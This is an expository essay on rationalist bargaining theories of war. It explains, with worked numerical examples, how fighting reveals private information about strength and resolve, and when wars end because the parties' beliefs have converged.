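# Fighting as information revelation, and what the end of a conflict shows about its cause

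## Why costly fighting needs an explanation

Bargaining theory, used in both economics and political science, treats wars, strikes and similar contests as failures to agree on terms. In one family of its models, opponents fight because each is unsure how strong or determined the other is, and they settle once they have learned enough from fighting. These models suggest a way to infer the cause of a conflict from how it ends. By this reasoning, a party that stops after learning about its opponent was fighting because of something it did not know, while a party that keeps fighting despite what it has learned had some other reason. Whether this inference works depends on what the other reasons could be, and on why wanting the prize is not enough to explain fighting.

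*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes an older approach in which scholars looked for the motive behind a war, such as territory or status, and treated it as a sufficient explanation. But such motives are common, and most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with real conflicts of interest. A motive also doesn't explain why the parties accept the losses of war over something they could have divided without fighting. If one side is sure to win, the other could concede at the start. If the war is going to end in a standoff, they could agree to that outcome in advance and keep their armies.

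### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, can divide a prize worth 100 in any proportion. If they fight to the finish, the winner takes all of it. A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance, and the fight costs each of them 10 whoever wins. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. So A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50, and B will let A have up to 70, since that leaves B with 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 but less than 70 gives both parties more than they can expect from fighting.

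A party's reservation value is the least it would accept instead of fighting on, here 50 for A and 30 for B. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both prefer to fighting. It is 20 wide because A and B save their combined costs of 20 by settling. A's strength, its chance of winning a fight to the finish, determines who gets the larger share, but raising it does not close the range. If A wins 80% of the time, the range runs from 70 to 90.

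The general result comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which sets the value of the prize at 1 and A's probability of winning at p. If fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both parties than fighting. This range has some width whenever fighting costs anything. The assumptions are fairly weak. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither party knows it. Neither party can prefer a gamble on the whole prize to a sure share of the same average value. The prize must also divide finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

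Given this result, two familiar explanations of war fail. The first is that a side can gain by fighting. A expects 50 from war, which may be far more than it held before, but A and B could have divided 20 more between them by agreeing on the likely outcome beforehand. The second is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from using force. Anarchy makes fighting possible, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would choose a more destructive option over a less destructive one. Fearon also sets aside, without dismissing them, leaders who misjudge the losses from war and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He asks what explanations remain when the parties account for the losses and bear them.

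The puzzle also arises outside war. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares it to economist John Hicks's paradox about strikes. If a firm and a union can both foresee the wage a strike will end in, they could agree on that wage today and keep the output and pay they would lose during the strike.

### Private information and the reason to hide it

Private information is something one party knows about itself, such as its strength, that the other does not. A type is one possible version of a party, defined by its private information. For example, B may be the weak type or the strong type, and B knows which, while A knows only the probability of each. Besides strength, parties most often hide their resolve, which is their willingness to bear the costs of fighting given what is at stake. The calculations above include resolve in the cost figure because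 Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the stakes, so the more a party cares about the prize, the lower its cost.

Disagreement about strength can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A still thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, while B, which has a weapon A doesn't know about, puts its own chance at 70%. If each expects to lose 10 by fighting, A will hold out for at least 50 of the 100 at stake and B for at least 60, so no division satisfies both.

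Disagreement about the odds is only part of the explanation. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate (Fearon takes this principle from the game theorist John Harsanyi), so B's confidence must rest on something A does not know. If B told A, and A believed it, they would agree on the odds, see the range again and avoid the costs of fighting. A full explanation must therefore include why B keeps quiet or why A does not believe B.

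Fearon's answer is that each party wants favorable terms as well as a settlement without fighting. A party can gain by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and sometimes by concealing strength that an opponent could prepare against. Uncertainty about resolve, for example, can lead to a fight. Suppose both parties agree that A wins 60% of the time, but A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is 10 if B is resolute and 30 if it is not. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is irresolute. A makes a single demand, and B either concedes or fights, conceding if indifferent. Both types concede a demand for 70. Only the irresolute type concedes a demand for 90, which is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average. A therefore demands 90, which leads to a fight 40% of the time that a demand for 70 would have avoided.

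Asking B beforehand does not help, because an irresolute B would also claim to be resolute in order to bring the demand down. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. Actions such as mobilising troops can convince A, but only if a less resolute B would avoid them, often because they bring a real danger of war. In the extreme case, A judges B's resolve from the fighting itself.

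None of this requires A or B to wish the other harm. Fearon's historical cases support this reasonably well. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London that "some blustering" from St Petersburg was certain. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had repeatedly offered a compromise. Japan could not close the gap between these estimates by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

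Peace can be harder to secure when a party hides its strength than when it hides only its resolve. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, show that when only resolve is private, a mediator can secure peace by proposing a split in proportion to strength. In the example, that means 60 for A and 40 for B, which every type prefers to a costly fight at the same odds. When strength is private, there may be no proposal that every type accepts. Suppose A wins 60% of the time if it is weak and 90% if it is strong, fighting costs each side 10 as before, and B thinks there is a one in five chance that A is strong. The strong type will not accept less than 80, but B would rather fight both types, for an average of 24, than concede 80 to both and keep 20. No single split suits everyone, and a scheme that gave the strong type more would tempt the weak type to pose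 as strong.

In theory, hidden strength is the harder obstacle to overcome, but Fearon found less of it in the historical record than he expected. If leaders often had private information about strength, they should sometimes have lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refused to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders frequently revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He allowed that disagreements about strength might arise more often because wars are hard to predict, even when both sides have the same facts, than because either side keeps secrets.

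### Commitment problems

A commitment problem exists when a settlement that both parties would prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both are fully informed. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live and let live than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep an agreement to leave each other alone.

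The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that A wins 60% of the time in an open fight, 75% if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A split of 60 to 40 still beats an open fight for both. But A will keep to a settlement only if it receives at least 75 − 10 = 65, and B will only if A receives no more than 45 + 10 = 55. No split meets both conditions, so none would last, including those that both sides prefer to an open fight. Fearon doubts that this situation often causes a war by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack whatever the terms. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable settlements and make other problems harder to resolve.

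Commitment also fails when one party expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, or when the thing in dispute would make whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid. In his pure version of the problem, the parties understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is greedy, but their situation still gives them reason for distrust.

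Fearon gave prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy site, their own category, though he thought they rarely mattered. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats them as a commitment problem instead. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can still draw lots for it, with a 60% chance for A. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and fighting is worth only 50 and 30, so both prefer the draw. But if B loses the draw, it holds nothing and would do better to fight, which would still bring it 30 on average. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two litigants the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. His argument seems right, but it assumes that the parties would accept a lottery over a holy site if someone could enforce the result. Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology can rule out a lottery too.

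### A preference for fighting

The argument so far treats the fight as a pure cost. Fearon's result explicitly excepts states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake". A party has a preference for fighting if it values the fight itself or the other's loss, apart from what it wins. Spite is the plainest example. This preference produces a fight only if it exceeds the two sides' combined costs, which are 20 here. If A values the fight at 15, its reservation value rises from 50 to 65. B then has to concede more for peace, but the splits between 65 and 70 remain open. If A values the fight at more than 20, no settlement is better for both, so they fight, and it would be misleading to say that their bargaining had failed.

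In theory, complete information would prevent fights caused by private information, but not fights caused by commitment problems or a strong enough preference for fighting. Under complete information, each party knows the other's strength, costs and aims. A would therefore know exactly what B will concede, and a fight that depended on A's ignorance would never start.

Powell complains that the informational models left such fights out, and he offers the 1930s as a case they describe badly. Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and with France it made larger and larger concessions in the hope of finding one that would satisfy him. The models fit this period, but after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it understood Hitler's aims. This knowledge brought war closer, because Britain learned that it would rather fight than make the concessions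 needed to satisfy him. Powell grants that uncertainty remained in 1939, and that Germany may have doubted whether Britain would stand firm over Poland. He finds it much harder to explain the German air offensive and invasion plans of 1940 as results of uncertainty.

### War as a lottery and war as a process

The calculations above treat the fight as a single lottery in which A and B bear their costs, chance picks a winner, and the winner takes the prize. Neither side makes an offer once the fight has begun, and neither learns anything until it is over. Fearon's model makes this simplification, as do Baliga and Sjöström for most of their survey. It is enough to show that a bargaining range exists, but it cannot explain why a fight stops in its third month rather than its thirtieth, because a single draw settles every fight.

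Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, starts from the observation that nearly all wars end because the parties agree to stop while they could still fight on. Fighting is then part of bargaining, and a theory of war has to explain why the parties must fight before they can agree. Wagner argues that models that leave out settlement during a war are misleading even about how wars begin. When deciding whether to go to war, a party that expects to settle after a few battles weighs much smaller losses than one that expects to fight to the finish.

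In a process model, fighting comes in rounds, with offers in between. In Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), states suffer losses in each stretch of fighting and risk military collapse while it lasts. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) model a government and a rebel group, one of which makes offers while they fight, and note that the two parties could also be two states, or a union and a firm. A party's reservation value is now whatever it expects from fighting on, so it changes as battles and rejected offers change that expectation, rather than staying fixed at 50 or 30. Slantchev, who studies costly conflict between fully informed states, adds that each party can base its next action on what the other has done so far, which a single lottery does not allow.

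If a fight can stop at any point, when it stops may depend on what caused it. Lake and Wan write that a war that began from an information or commitment problem can end when that problem is resolved. A fight caused by private information should stop when the parties have learned enough. Learning should not help end a fight between parties that already know each other but cannot trust a deal to hold, and it should help little when a party values the fight itself. An observer usually has to infer the cause, which the parties may have good reason to hide, from the ending, which anyone can see. If different causes predict different endings, can the ending reveal the cause?

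## How fighting reveals strength and resolve

While A and B fight, A can learn about B from how the battles go and from how B responds to A's offers. B can use its responses to mislead A. A weak B may reject a reasonable offer because a strong B would, hoping that A will mistake it for the strong type and offer more. It can't mislead A in the same way through the battles, because it can't make its army hold under attack just by deciding to.

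In most bargaining, each side learns about the other only from its replies to offers. A seller learns something about how much a buyer would pay each time the buyer refuses a price, but haggling does not test whether the buyer could really do better elsewhere. Wagner argued that war is different because fighting produces evidence of how a fight to the finish would go, whatever the parties claim. In his model, each state has its own estimate of its chance of winning and of the losses ahead. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, quotes him comparing limited fighting to "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about a fight to the finish. He builds on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who observed that an army can fight to change what the enemy expects from the rest of the war, rather than to bring the enemy closer to defeat.

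Battles are imperfect evidence of strength. Even if B's army is weak, it can win by luck, or B can commit its last reserves to one battle to look stronger than it is. But this bluff uses up the strength B is pretending to have, so B cannot keep it up for long. Refusing an offer, by contrast, uses up no strength until the next battle starts.

Powell's 2004 model includes both sources of evidence. A makes offers between battles, so by the tenth battle it knows that B's army has survived nine and that B has rejected every offer so far. Powell agrees with Wagner that A learns from battles, but in his model A also learns from B's responses to its offers, and each source affects how much A learns from the other.

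### A war fought in rounds

Each round of Powell's model begins with an offer from A. If B accepts, the war ends and the agreement binds them both. If B refuses, they fight a battle, which is costly for both and which neither can break off. If one side collapses during the battle, the other takes the whole prize. If neither collapses, the next round begins. B's private information is either its cost of fighting or its risk of collapse.

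*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) points out that in a civil war, a government's resources may be public while a rebel group's money and popular support are not. Even rebels with solid proof of their strength may prefer to hide it, because a government that knew who was funding them could cut off the money.

Suppose, for example, that B's risk of collapse in each round is 5% if it is strong and 20% if it is weak. If B survives the round, A then has a 10% risk of collapse. Each round costs each side 3, and the prize is again worth 100. A strong B that fought to the finish would win about 66% of the time, and the war would last seven rounds on average and cost it about 21, so its reservation value is about 45. A weak B would win 29% of the time at a cost of about 11, so its reservation value is about 18. At the start, A thinks B has a one in four chance of being strong, so the odds of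 strong against weak are 1 to 3.

### What survival reveals

Suppose for now that A makes no offers and only watches whether B survives, and that B is one of 400 possible opponents, 100 strong and 300 weak. Each round eliminates 5% of the remaining strong opponents and 20% of the remaining weak ones, so the strong make up a growing share of those still fighting.

| Rounds fought | Strong opponents left | Weak opponents left | Chance that a survivor is strong |
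|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 5 | 77 | 98 | 44% |
| 10 | 60 | 32 | 65% |
| 20 | 36 | 3 | 91% |

Powell's updating rule gives the same result for any pair of risks. Let k be the strong type's risk of collapse in each round and k' the weak type's. A strong B survives one round with probability 1 − k, and it survives r rounds with probability (1 − k)^r. For a weak B the probability is (1 − k')^r. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

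odds after r rounds = prior odds × ((1 − k) / (1 − k'))^r

In the example, each round multiplies the odds that B is strong by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Five rounds multiply them by 2.36, which turns odds of 1 to 3 into 0.79 to 1, or a 44% chance. Ten rounds multiply them by 5.58, which makes them 1.86 to 1, or 65%. A's risk of collapse does not affect these odds because it is the same whichever type A is facing.

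A learns faster when the two types' risks of collapse are further apart. With risks of 5% and 20%, it takes seven rounds for A to think B is more likely strong than weak. If the weak type's risk were 8%, it would take 35. Baliga and Sjöström derive a continuous-time version of the rule, in which the odds grow at a rate equal to the difference between the two types' rates of collapse. This suggests that a government fighting rebels in mountains or forests will learn slowly, because even a weak group that can hide will rarely collapse in any given month, so its survival is not much evidence of strength.

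A can also be wrong for a long time. About 11% of weak opponents survive ten rounds, and A will then give each of them a 65% chance of being strong. The evidence comes from a small number of chance events, so it can mislead A even though B did not fake it.

The rule also depends on assumptions that often fail in real wars. It assumes that the risk of collapse is constant, but armies wear out, and a B that was strong in the first month may be weak by the twentieth. It assumes that battles are independent, but the same bad weather or incompetent general may decide several in a row, in which case ten battles provide less information than the formula implies. It also assumes that A knows the risk of collapse for each type. If A is unsure of those risks, B's survival through ten rounds could mean that B is strong, or that weak opponents are harder to defeat than A thought.

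### Why the offers rise

A can screen B without waiting for battles to sort the weak from the strong, by making an offer that a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects. Suppose A in the example would offer 45 after one more round of fighting, and a strong B will not take less. A weak B could also hold out for the 45, but it would have to survive the round first. Fighting would lose it 3. It would then have an 8% chance of surviving while A collapses, which would win it the full 100, a 72% chance that neither side collapses and it gets the 45, and a 20% chance of collapsing and getting nothing. Waiting is therefore worth −3 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.72 × 45, or about 37, to a weak B.

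A can now offer slightly more than 37 before the round starts. A weak B accepts. A strong B refuses, fights for one round and then, if neither side has collapsed, settles for 45. A expects about 59 from this plan, compared with 55 from offering both types 45 at the start. A gains the extra 4 by offering the weak type less, but takes a one in four risk of having to fight a round against a strong B.

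In Powell's model, A makes a longer series of rising offers when B could be one of many types instead of two. Each offer is just good enough for the weakest remaining types to accept, so A then faces a stronger group on average. Weaker types accept the earlier, worse offers because waiting for a better one is riskier for them. When only costs are private, the types with higher costs settle first because they lose more by waiting. In both cases, A can roughly infer B's type from when it settles and what it accepts.

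A refusal is less conclusive when some weak opponents also refuse. Baliga and Sjöström call this the weak type's option to "feign strength" by rejecting every offer until A makes one good enough for the strong type. Suppose half of weak opponents accept A's first offer and the other half hold out. A refusal then doubles the odds that B is strong, from 1:3 to 2:3. If B also survives a round of fighting, the odds rise by another factor of 1.19, and the chance that B is strong is 44%. A would learn as much from five battles without an offer.

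This only works if the offer has some chance of being accepted. If A demands a surrender that even a weak B would refuse, A learns nothing from the refusal. A must also correctly estimate how often weak opponents refuse. If nearly all of them do, A learns little from a refusal and has to rely on the battles again.

Powell also assumes that B can trust A to keep an agreement. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, examines what happens when a government can revise its terms downward after a rebel group accepts. In the example, a B that takes 37 has revealed that it is weak. A then has a reason to cut the offer, because it knows B would take as little as 18 rather than fight on. A weak B that expects this will not accept 37, so the offer does not distinguish it from a strong B. Fearon uses this "ratchet effect" to explain why, in virtually all interstate and civil wars, the two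 sides fight for long periods without exchanging serious offers. In those periods A still sees how the battles go and that B has not given up, but it has no refusals of serious offers to interpret.

### Why only holding out reveals resolve

The updating rule also shows why the results of battles reveal nothing directly about resolve. Suppose two possible versions of B have the same army, but one cares much more about the prize. Their risks of collapse are equal, so k = k', and each battle multiplies the odds by 1. Even after fifty battles, A has learned nothing about B's resolve from the results. A can learn about it from B's decision to fight the next battle when it could have stopped.

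An irresolute B can make the same decision, just as it can claim to be resolute. It loses nothing by making the claim, but its losses from another month of fighting are greater, relative to what it hopes to win, than a resolute B's would be. Some irresolute opponents will therefore stop, so if B keeps fighting, A can infer that B is more likely to be resolute.

In a war of attrition model, staying in the contest harms each side, and the first to quit loses the prize. Biologists developed early versions to study contests between animals. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, analyse a version in which staying in carries a growing risk of a disaster that neither side controls, such as the use of nuclear weapons. If one side concedes before disaster strikes, it gets a safe payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. If disaster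 comes first, both get nothing. The sides make no offers and receive no outside news, so each can observe only how far the confrontation has gone and that the other has not yet conceded.

Each side privately estimates what winning would be worth to it, and in the equilibrium that Sorokin and Winter study, the side with the higher estimate holds out longer. Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a party with value x is about to concede. An opponent with a lower value would already have conceded, so the opponent's value lies between x and 1. If the party waits until opponents with values up to x + d would have conceded, where d is small, it has a d/(1 − x) chance of winning an extra x. The delay is therefore worth xd/(1 − x), which is also the most additional risk of disaster the party will accept. Compounding these small risks from a value of zero up to x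 gives the total chance of disaster at which the party concedes, 1 − (1 − x)e^x.

A party with a value of 0.25 therefore concedes when the accumulated risk reaches about 4%. With a value of 0.5, it stays until about 18%, and with 0.9, until about 75%. At the start, each side expects the other's value to be 0.5 on average. If the risk reaches 18% and neither has conceded, each knows that the other's value is above 0.5 and now expects it to be 0.75 on average. A party with a value of 0.25 could also have stayed that long, but only by accepting a risk that the prize did not justify.

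The winner learns more from the ending than the loser does. Each value a side might place on the prize has a different stopping point, so when the loser concedes, the winner can work out exactly what the prize was worth to the loser. The loser learns only that the winner valued the prize more. At the outset, the loser could have worked out how far it would go if the other side stayed in, and it quits because it reaches that point, not because of a surprise.

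Sorokin and Winter also show that more private information can make a confrontation less dangerous. In their model, the parties may be unsure even of their own stakes. If both start out in the same position and each privately comes to judge its own stakes more accurately, without becoming more optimistic on average, the confrontation is more likely to end before disaster. A party that discovers it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one concession ends the confrontation. This outweighs the greater persistence of parties that discover they have a lot to gain. Raising the stakes themselves makes disaster more likely. Better information for only one party can also make disaster more likely when the parties start out unequal.

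These results depend on which equilibrium the parties play. A war of attrition can have several, and in some of them one of two identical parties holds out longer only because both expect it to. Sorokin and Winter rule these out by assuming that each side believes there is a tiny chance the other will never concede. Without this assumption, holding out for a long time can reflect expectations about who will give way as well as how much each side wants the prize.

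### When offers can replace battles

If A can make only one offer before each battle, doubt about either B's costs or B's strength can lead to fighting, because A has a reason to start with a low offer and let the battle put pressure on B. Powell finds that when A can make many offers in quick succession before a battle, doubt about costs can disappear, or stop mattering, before anyone fights. Doubt about strength still leaves some risk of at least one battle, unless A immediately offers enough to satisfy the strongest type of B.

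Suppose first that A is unsure only about B's costs. Everyone knows that B has the strong type's 5% risk of collapse, but A does not know whether each round costs B 1 or 3. A's own cost is now 1 per round. B's reservation value is about 59 if its cost is low and 45 if its cost is high. A expects only 28 from a fight to the finish with either type, because B bears its own costs and they do not affect A's chance of winning. If A offers 59, it keeps 41, which is much better than 28. A would like to give the high-cost type less, and it can try a lower offer. But if B rejects that offer, A would rather raise it than fight to the finish, and B knows this. When A can raise its offer within minutes, even a high-cost B has little reason to accept much less than 59. A loses most of the benefit of screening, but the two sides settle without a battle.

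Doubt about B's strength makes A unsure of its own payoff from fighting. Suppose again that B's risk of collapse is 5% if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, with a one in four chance that it is strong, and that each round costs each side 1. B will accept no less than 59 if it is strong, but would take 25 if it is weak. A expects 28 from a fight to the finish if B is strong and 68 if B is weak, a weighted average of 58. Offering 59 at once would satisfy either type but leave A with only 41, so A prefers to fight.

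More talking does not solve this problem. Suppose A offers 40, well above what a weak B could expect from fighting. If A would raise the offer to 59 as soon as B refused, both a weak B and a strong B would refuse, and A could not tell which one it faced. A battle separates them because a weak B is four times as likely to collapse in it, and because the prospect of fighting gives a weak B a reason to settle. Economists call this a case of interdependent values, meaning that one party's private information also changes what fighting is worth to the other.

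The exception is a settlement generous enough for the strongest type, which A will sometimes want to offer. In the example, this happens if A thinks the chance that B is strong is above about 66%, because A then expects less from fighting to the finish than the 41 it would keep by settling. It also happens if losses from fighting rise to 3 per round, because A then expects 49 from fighting to the finish but would keep 55 by giving B the 45 that the strong type requires. With rapid offers, A and B could then settle at the start, and A would never learn B's type.

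Powell's contrast could have depended on who makes the offers or in what order. To remove this dependence, Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) considers every possible bargaining procedure, including those with mediators. It uses a theorem called the revelation principle. By this theorem, any outcome of a procedure can be reproduced by a simpler one in which no party has a reason to lie about its type. So if peace is impossible under every such honest procedure, it is impossible under any procedure. Fey and Ramsay also require that either side can reject the terms and fight at any stage, even after seeing the final proposal.

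When the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting, they can avoid war by dividing the prize in proportion to their strength. Fey and Ramsay show that under any procedure that avoids war in this case, the settlement cannot depend on the parties' private information, so neither side has to reveal its resolve to get peace. When relative strength is uncertain, every procedure carries some chance of war if the costs of fighting are low. A third country or an international organisation can remove this risk by adding its own money to the settlement, so that both sides can be satisfied even when their demands add up to more than the prize.

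Baliga and Sjöström recount a different objection to Powell's result about strength, from Fearon, who pointed out that Powell's battles have a fixed length and that fighting one is the only way to reveal whether B is weak or strong. Neither side can interrupt a battle, so it takes just as long however quickly A makes offers. Baliga and Sjöström remove the fixed length by letting the time between offers shrink toward zero while the risk of collapse continues throughout. They still find that some fighting is unavoidable if A thinks B is likely enough to be weak, and that it can last a long time. The risk of battle in Powell's model therefore does not come only from his assumption about how battles work, although the size of that risk may.

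This may also help explain why Fearon found no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because an opponent refused to back down in a crisis. Before the first battle, a weak opponent can refuse almost as easily as a strong one, so a refusal is poor evidence of strength. If this explanation is right, the lack of such cases does not show that hidden strength is rare, because leaders get the evidence that would change their minds later, from the fighting.

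Powell proposes using the difference between the two cases to tell which kind of doubt lies behind a war. If the two sides could exchange offers easily and still went to battle, doubt about strength is a more likely explanation than doubt about costs. If they could exchange offers only slowly, or if B had reason to fear that A would cut its terms after B accepted, doubt about costs could also explain the battle. Powell finds that the pattern of fighting and offers can change a great deal with bargaining conditions, so an observer needs to know what those conditions were to use his test.

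## When beliefs have converged enough to settle

A and B can settle without agreeing on who would win. In the earlier example, fighting cost each side 10, and no split satisfied both because A thought it had a 60% chance of winning while B thought A had only a 30% chance. Suppose a few battles leave A's estimate at 60% but raise B's estimate of A's chance to 50%. B will now accept 40, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 60 to fighting on. They still disagree by ten points, and neither is certain who would win. With these costs, a bargaining range exists whenever their estimates of A's chance differ by less than 20 points.

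Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, argues that the two sides in a war can settle before they know who would win. Many writers on how wars end had thought that the sides needed to know this first. He defines beliefs as having converged when the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. If both give A a 60% chance of winning, they can divide the prize accordingly, even though either side could still win a fight to the finish.

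Even when a bargaining range exists, the two sides may keep fighting because one expects better terms if it holds out. Slantchev's 2006 correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* gives a more exact condition for settlement. Beliefs have converged enough when neither side can gain from further delay. Some doubt can remain, and how much depends on what the sides could lose and gain in another round of fighting.

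### A war over ten objectives

In Slantchev's model, A and B fight over a fixed number of military objectives, one battle at a time. Suppose there are ten and A holds five. If A wins the next battle it holds six, and if it loses it holds four. A takes the whole prize if it gets all ten, and B takes it if A has none. A and B also take turns proposing how to divide the prize. If B refuses A's offer, they fight a battle and then B makes an offer. If A refuses that, they fight another. Both sides suffer damage in every round of fighting, and both would rather have the same settlement sooner.

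A's chance of winning each battle determines its chance of winning the war. Starting from five objectives, A has a 50% chance of total victory if it wins half of its battles and an 88% chance if it wins 60% of them. A small difference in battlefield success therefore makes a large difference to what each side should accept. B knows A's true chance of winning each battle, but A does not. A thinks B could be weak, moderate or strong, and A would win fewer battles against a stronger B.

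Slantchev first works out what happens if A knows B's type too. A offers B exactly what B could expect from refusing, fighting one battle and then making its own offer. B accepts, and nobody fights. Both sides have already allowed for the randomness of battle in the terms, so it does not cause fighting here.

This benchmark depends on two assumptions. The first is that each side's offers and replies depend only on how many objectives it holds, not on earlier threats. Slantchev (2002), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, shows that without this assumption, threats to reject every later offer could support any division that both sides prefer to fighting to the finish. He sets these threats aside because a side one battle away from total defeat would not carry them out. The second assumption is that the objectives are valuable only for winning the war. In a 1998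 model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, states value the forts they hold, and fully informed states sometimes prefer to fight. Slantchev objects that giving the forts this value makes war profitable by assumption.

### Why battles leave every type possible

In a numerical example from Slantchev's correction, A wins 95% of battles against a weak B, 75% against a moderate B and 15% against a strong B. At the start, A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, 36% that it is moderate and 4% that it is strong. The table shows how one piece of evidence would change these estimates.

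| What A has seen | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| A wins a battle | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| A loses a battle | 19% | 58% | 22% |
| B refuses an offer that only the weak type would accept | 0% | 90% | 10% |

After each battle, A updates its odds on B's type by Powell's rule, but a battle never rules out a type, because a strong B sometimes loses and a weak B sometimes wins. After winning five battles in a row, A would still see about a one in 180,000 chance that B is strong. B's reply to an offer, however, can rule out a type. If a weak B would certainly have accepted, A learns from a refusal that B is not weak.

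Slantchev concludes that behaviour in negotiations reveals more than battles do. A battle can still change A's estimate more than a reply does. In the table, a lost battle raises the chance that B is strong to 22%, while a refusal raises it only to 10%. Slantchev grants that negotiation is so informative in his model partly because each side must make an offer when its turn comes. Real governments can refuse to talk, and he suggests that they often put off talks until an armistice because talking would reveal too much. During the long periods without serious offers that Fearon describes, A may be unable to rule out any type.

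An accepted offer may reveal nothing either, because, as Slantchev proves, the weaker types will accept any offer that the strong type accepts.

### The mistake in Proposition 2

In Proposition 2 of the original article, Slantchev claimed that when the parties are patient enough, the war lasts just long enough for A to identify B's type. A begins with an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight a battle and B makes an offer. A moderate B proposes terms that A accepts, while a strong B demands so much that A is sure to refuse. After another battle, A knows B is strong and gives it the terms a strong opponent requires.

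The mistake is in how A judges the moderate type's offer. Slantchev calculated A's prospects in the next battle as if B could still be either moderate or strong. But in this sequence only a moderate B makes an acceptable offer, so A should conclude from the offer that B is moderate. A would then expect to do better in the next battle and get better terms after it, so it would refuse unless B offered more.

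A moderate B therefore loses more by revealing itself than Slantchev had allowed for. If it is patient, it loses little from one more round of fighting compared with the better terms it could get by posing as strong. In the correction's numerical example, the prize is worth 100. When A holds six of the ten objectives and has ruled out the weak type, a moderate B would get 26 by making an offer that reveals its type. It can expect 56 if it instead makes an impossible demand, fights a battle and waits for A's next offer. Both remaining types make the same impossible demand, so A learns nothing from it.

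If the parties are very impatient, both types instead make the same acceptable offer, and the war ends without revealing which type B is. Between these extremes, a moderate B may settle while a strong B fights on, but Slantchev could not find a general condition that guarantees this. His result for patient parties assumes that if B unexpectedly made an acceptable offer, A would take B to be moderate, since a strong B would rather wait. If A drew no conclusion from the offer, a moderate B would do better to make it, and the two types would no longer behave alike.

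When A's turn comes, it can still test B by offering just enough that a moderate B would not want to pose as strong. Fighting and bargaining therefore still reveal information, and Slantchev maintains that all his substantive conclusions stand. He seems right about the principle of convergence, which does not require A to learn everything. But the correction weakens the idea that B's own proposals reveal its strength. In the model, the parties whose demands may reveal nothing are the patient ones, which also fight for longer.

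### Settling while still in doubt

Whether A tests B depends on how much A could lose by finding out if B is strong. Suppose a strong B will not take less than 60. A weak B will accept 50 now, because the losses and risk of another round of fighting would be at least as great as the 10 it could gain by holding out for 60. A would lose 5 in another round. If A offers 60 at once, either type accepts and the war ends. If A offers 50, a weak B accepts and A concedes 10 less, but a strong B refuses, and A loses 5 in another round and then concedes 60, for a total of 65.

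Let w be the chance that B is weak. Offering 50 costs A an average of 50w + 65(1 − w), which is less than 60 only if w is more than one third. If w is one half, offering 50 costs A 57.5 on average, so it is worth trying. If w is one fifth, it costs 62, so A is better off offering 60. A then has a 20% chance of paying 10 more than necessary, but offering 50 to avoid this would cost it 2 more on average.

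The threshold depends on the costs of fighting and how much the types differ. If another round cost A 20 instead of 5, A would test B only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be weak. The threshold would also rise if a weak B required 59, because A could then save only 1. Similarly, in Slantchev's model, A has little to gain by telling the possible types apart when they are similar in strength, and wars tend to be shorter.

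In his correction, the condition for testing has the same form. A tests as long as the odds that B is strong are below the ratio of the gain from a successful test to the loss from a round of delay. In his numerical example, when A holds six objectives, it stops testing once it thinks B is more than 30% likely to be strong. The threshold is about the same at five or seven objectives but reaches 80% at nine.

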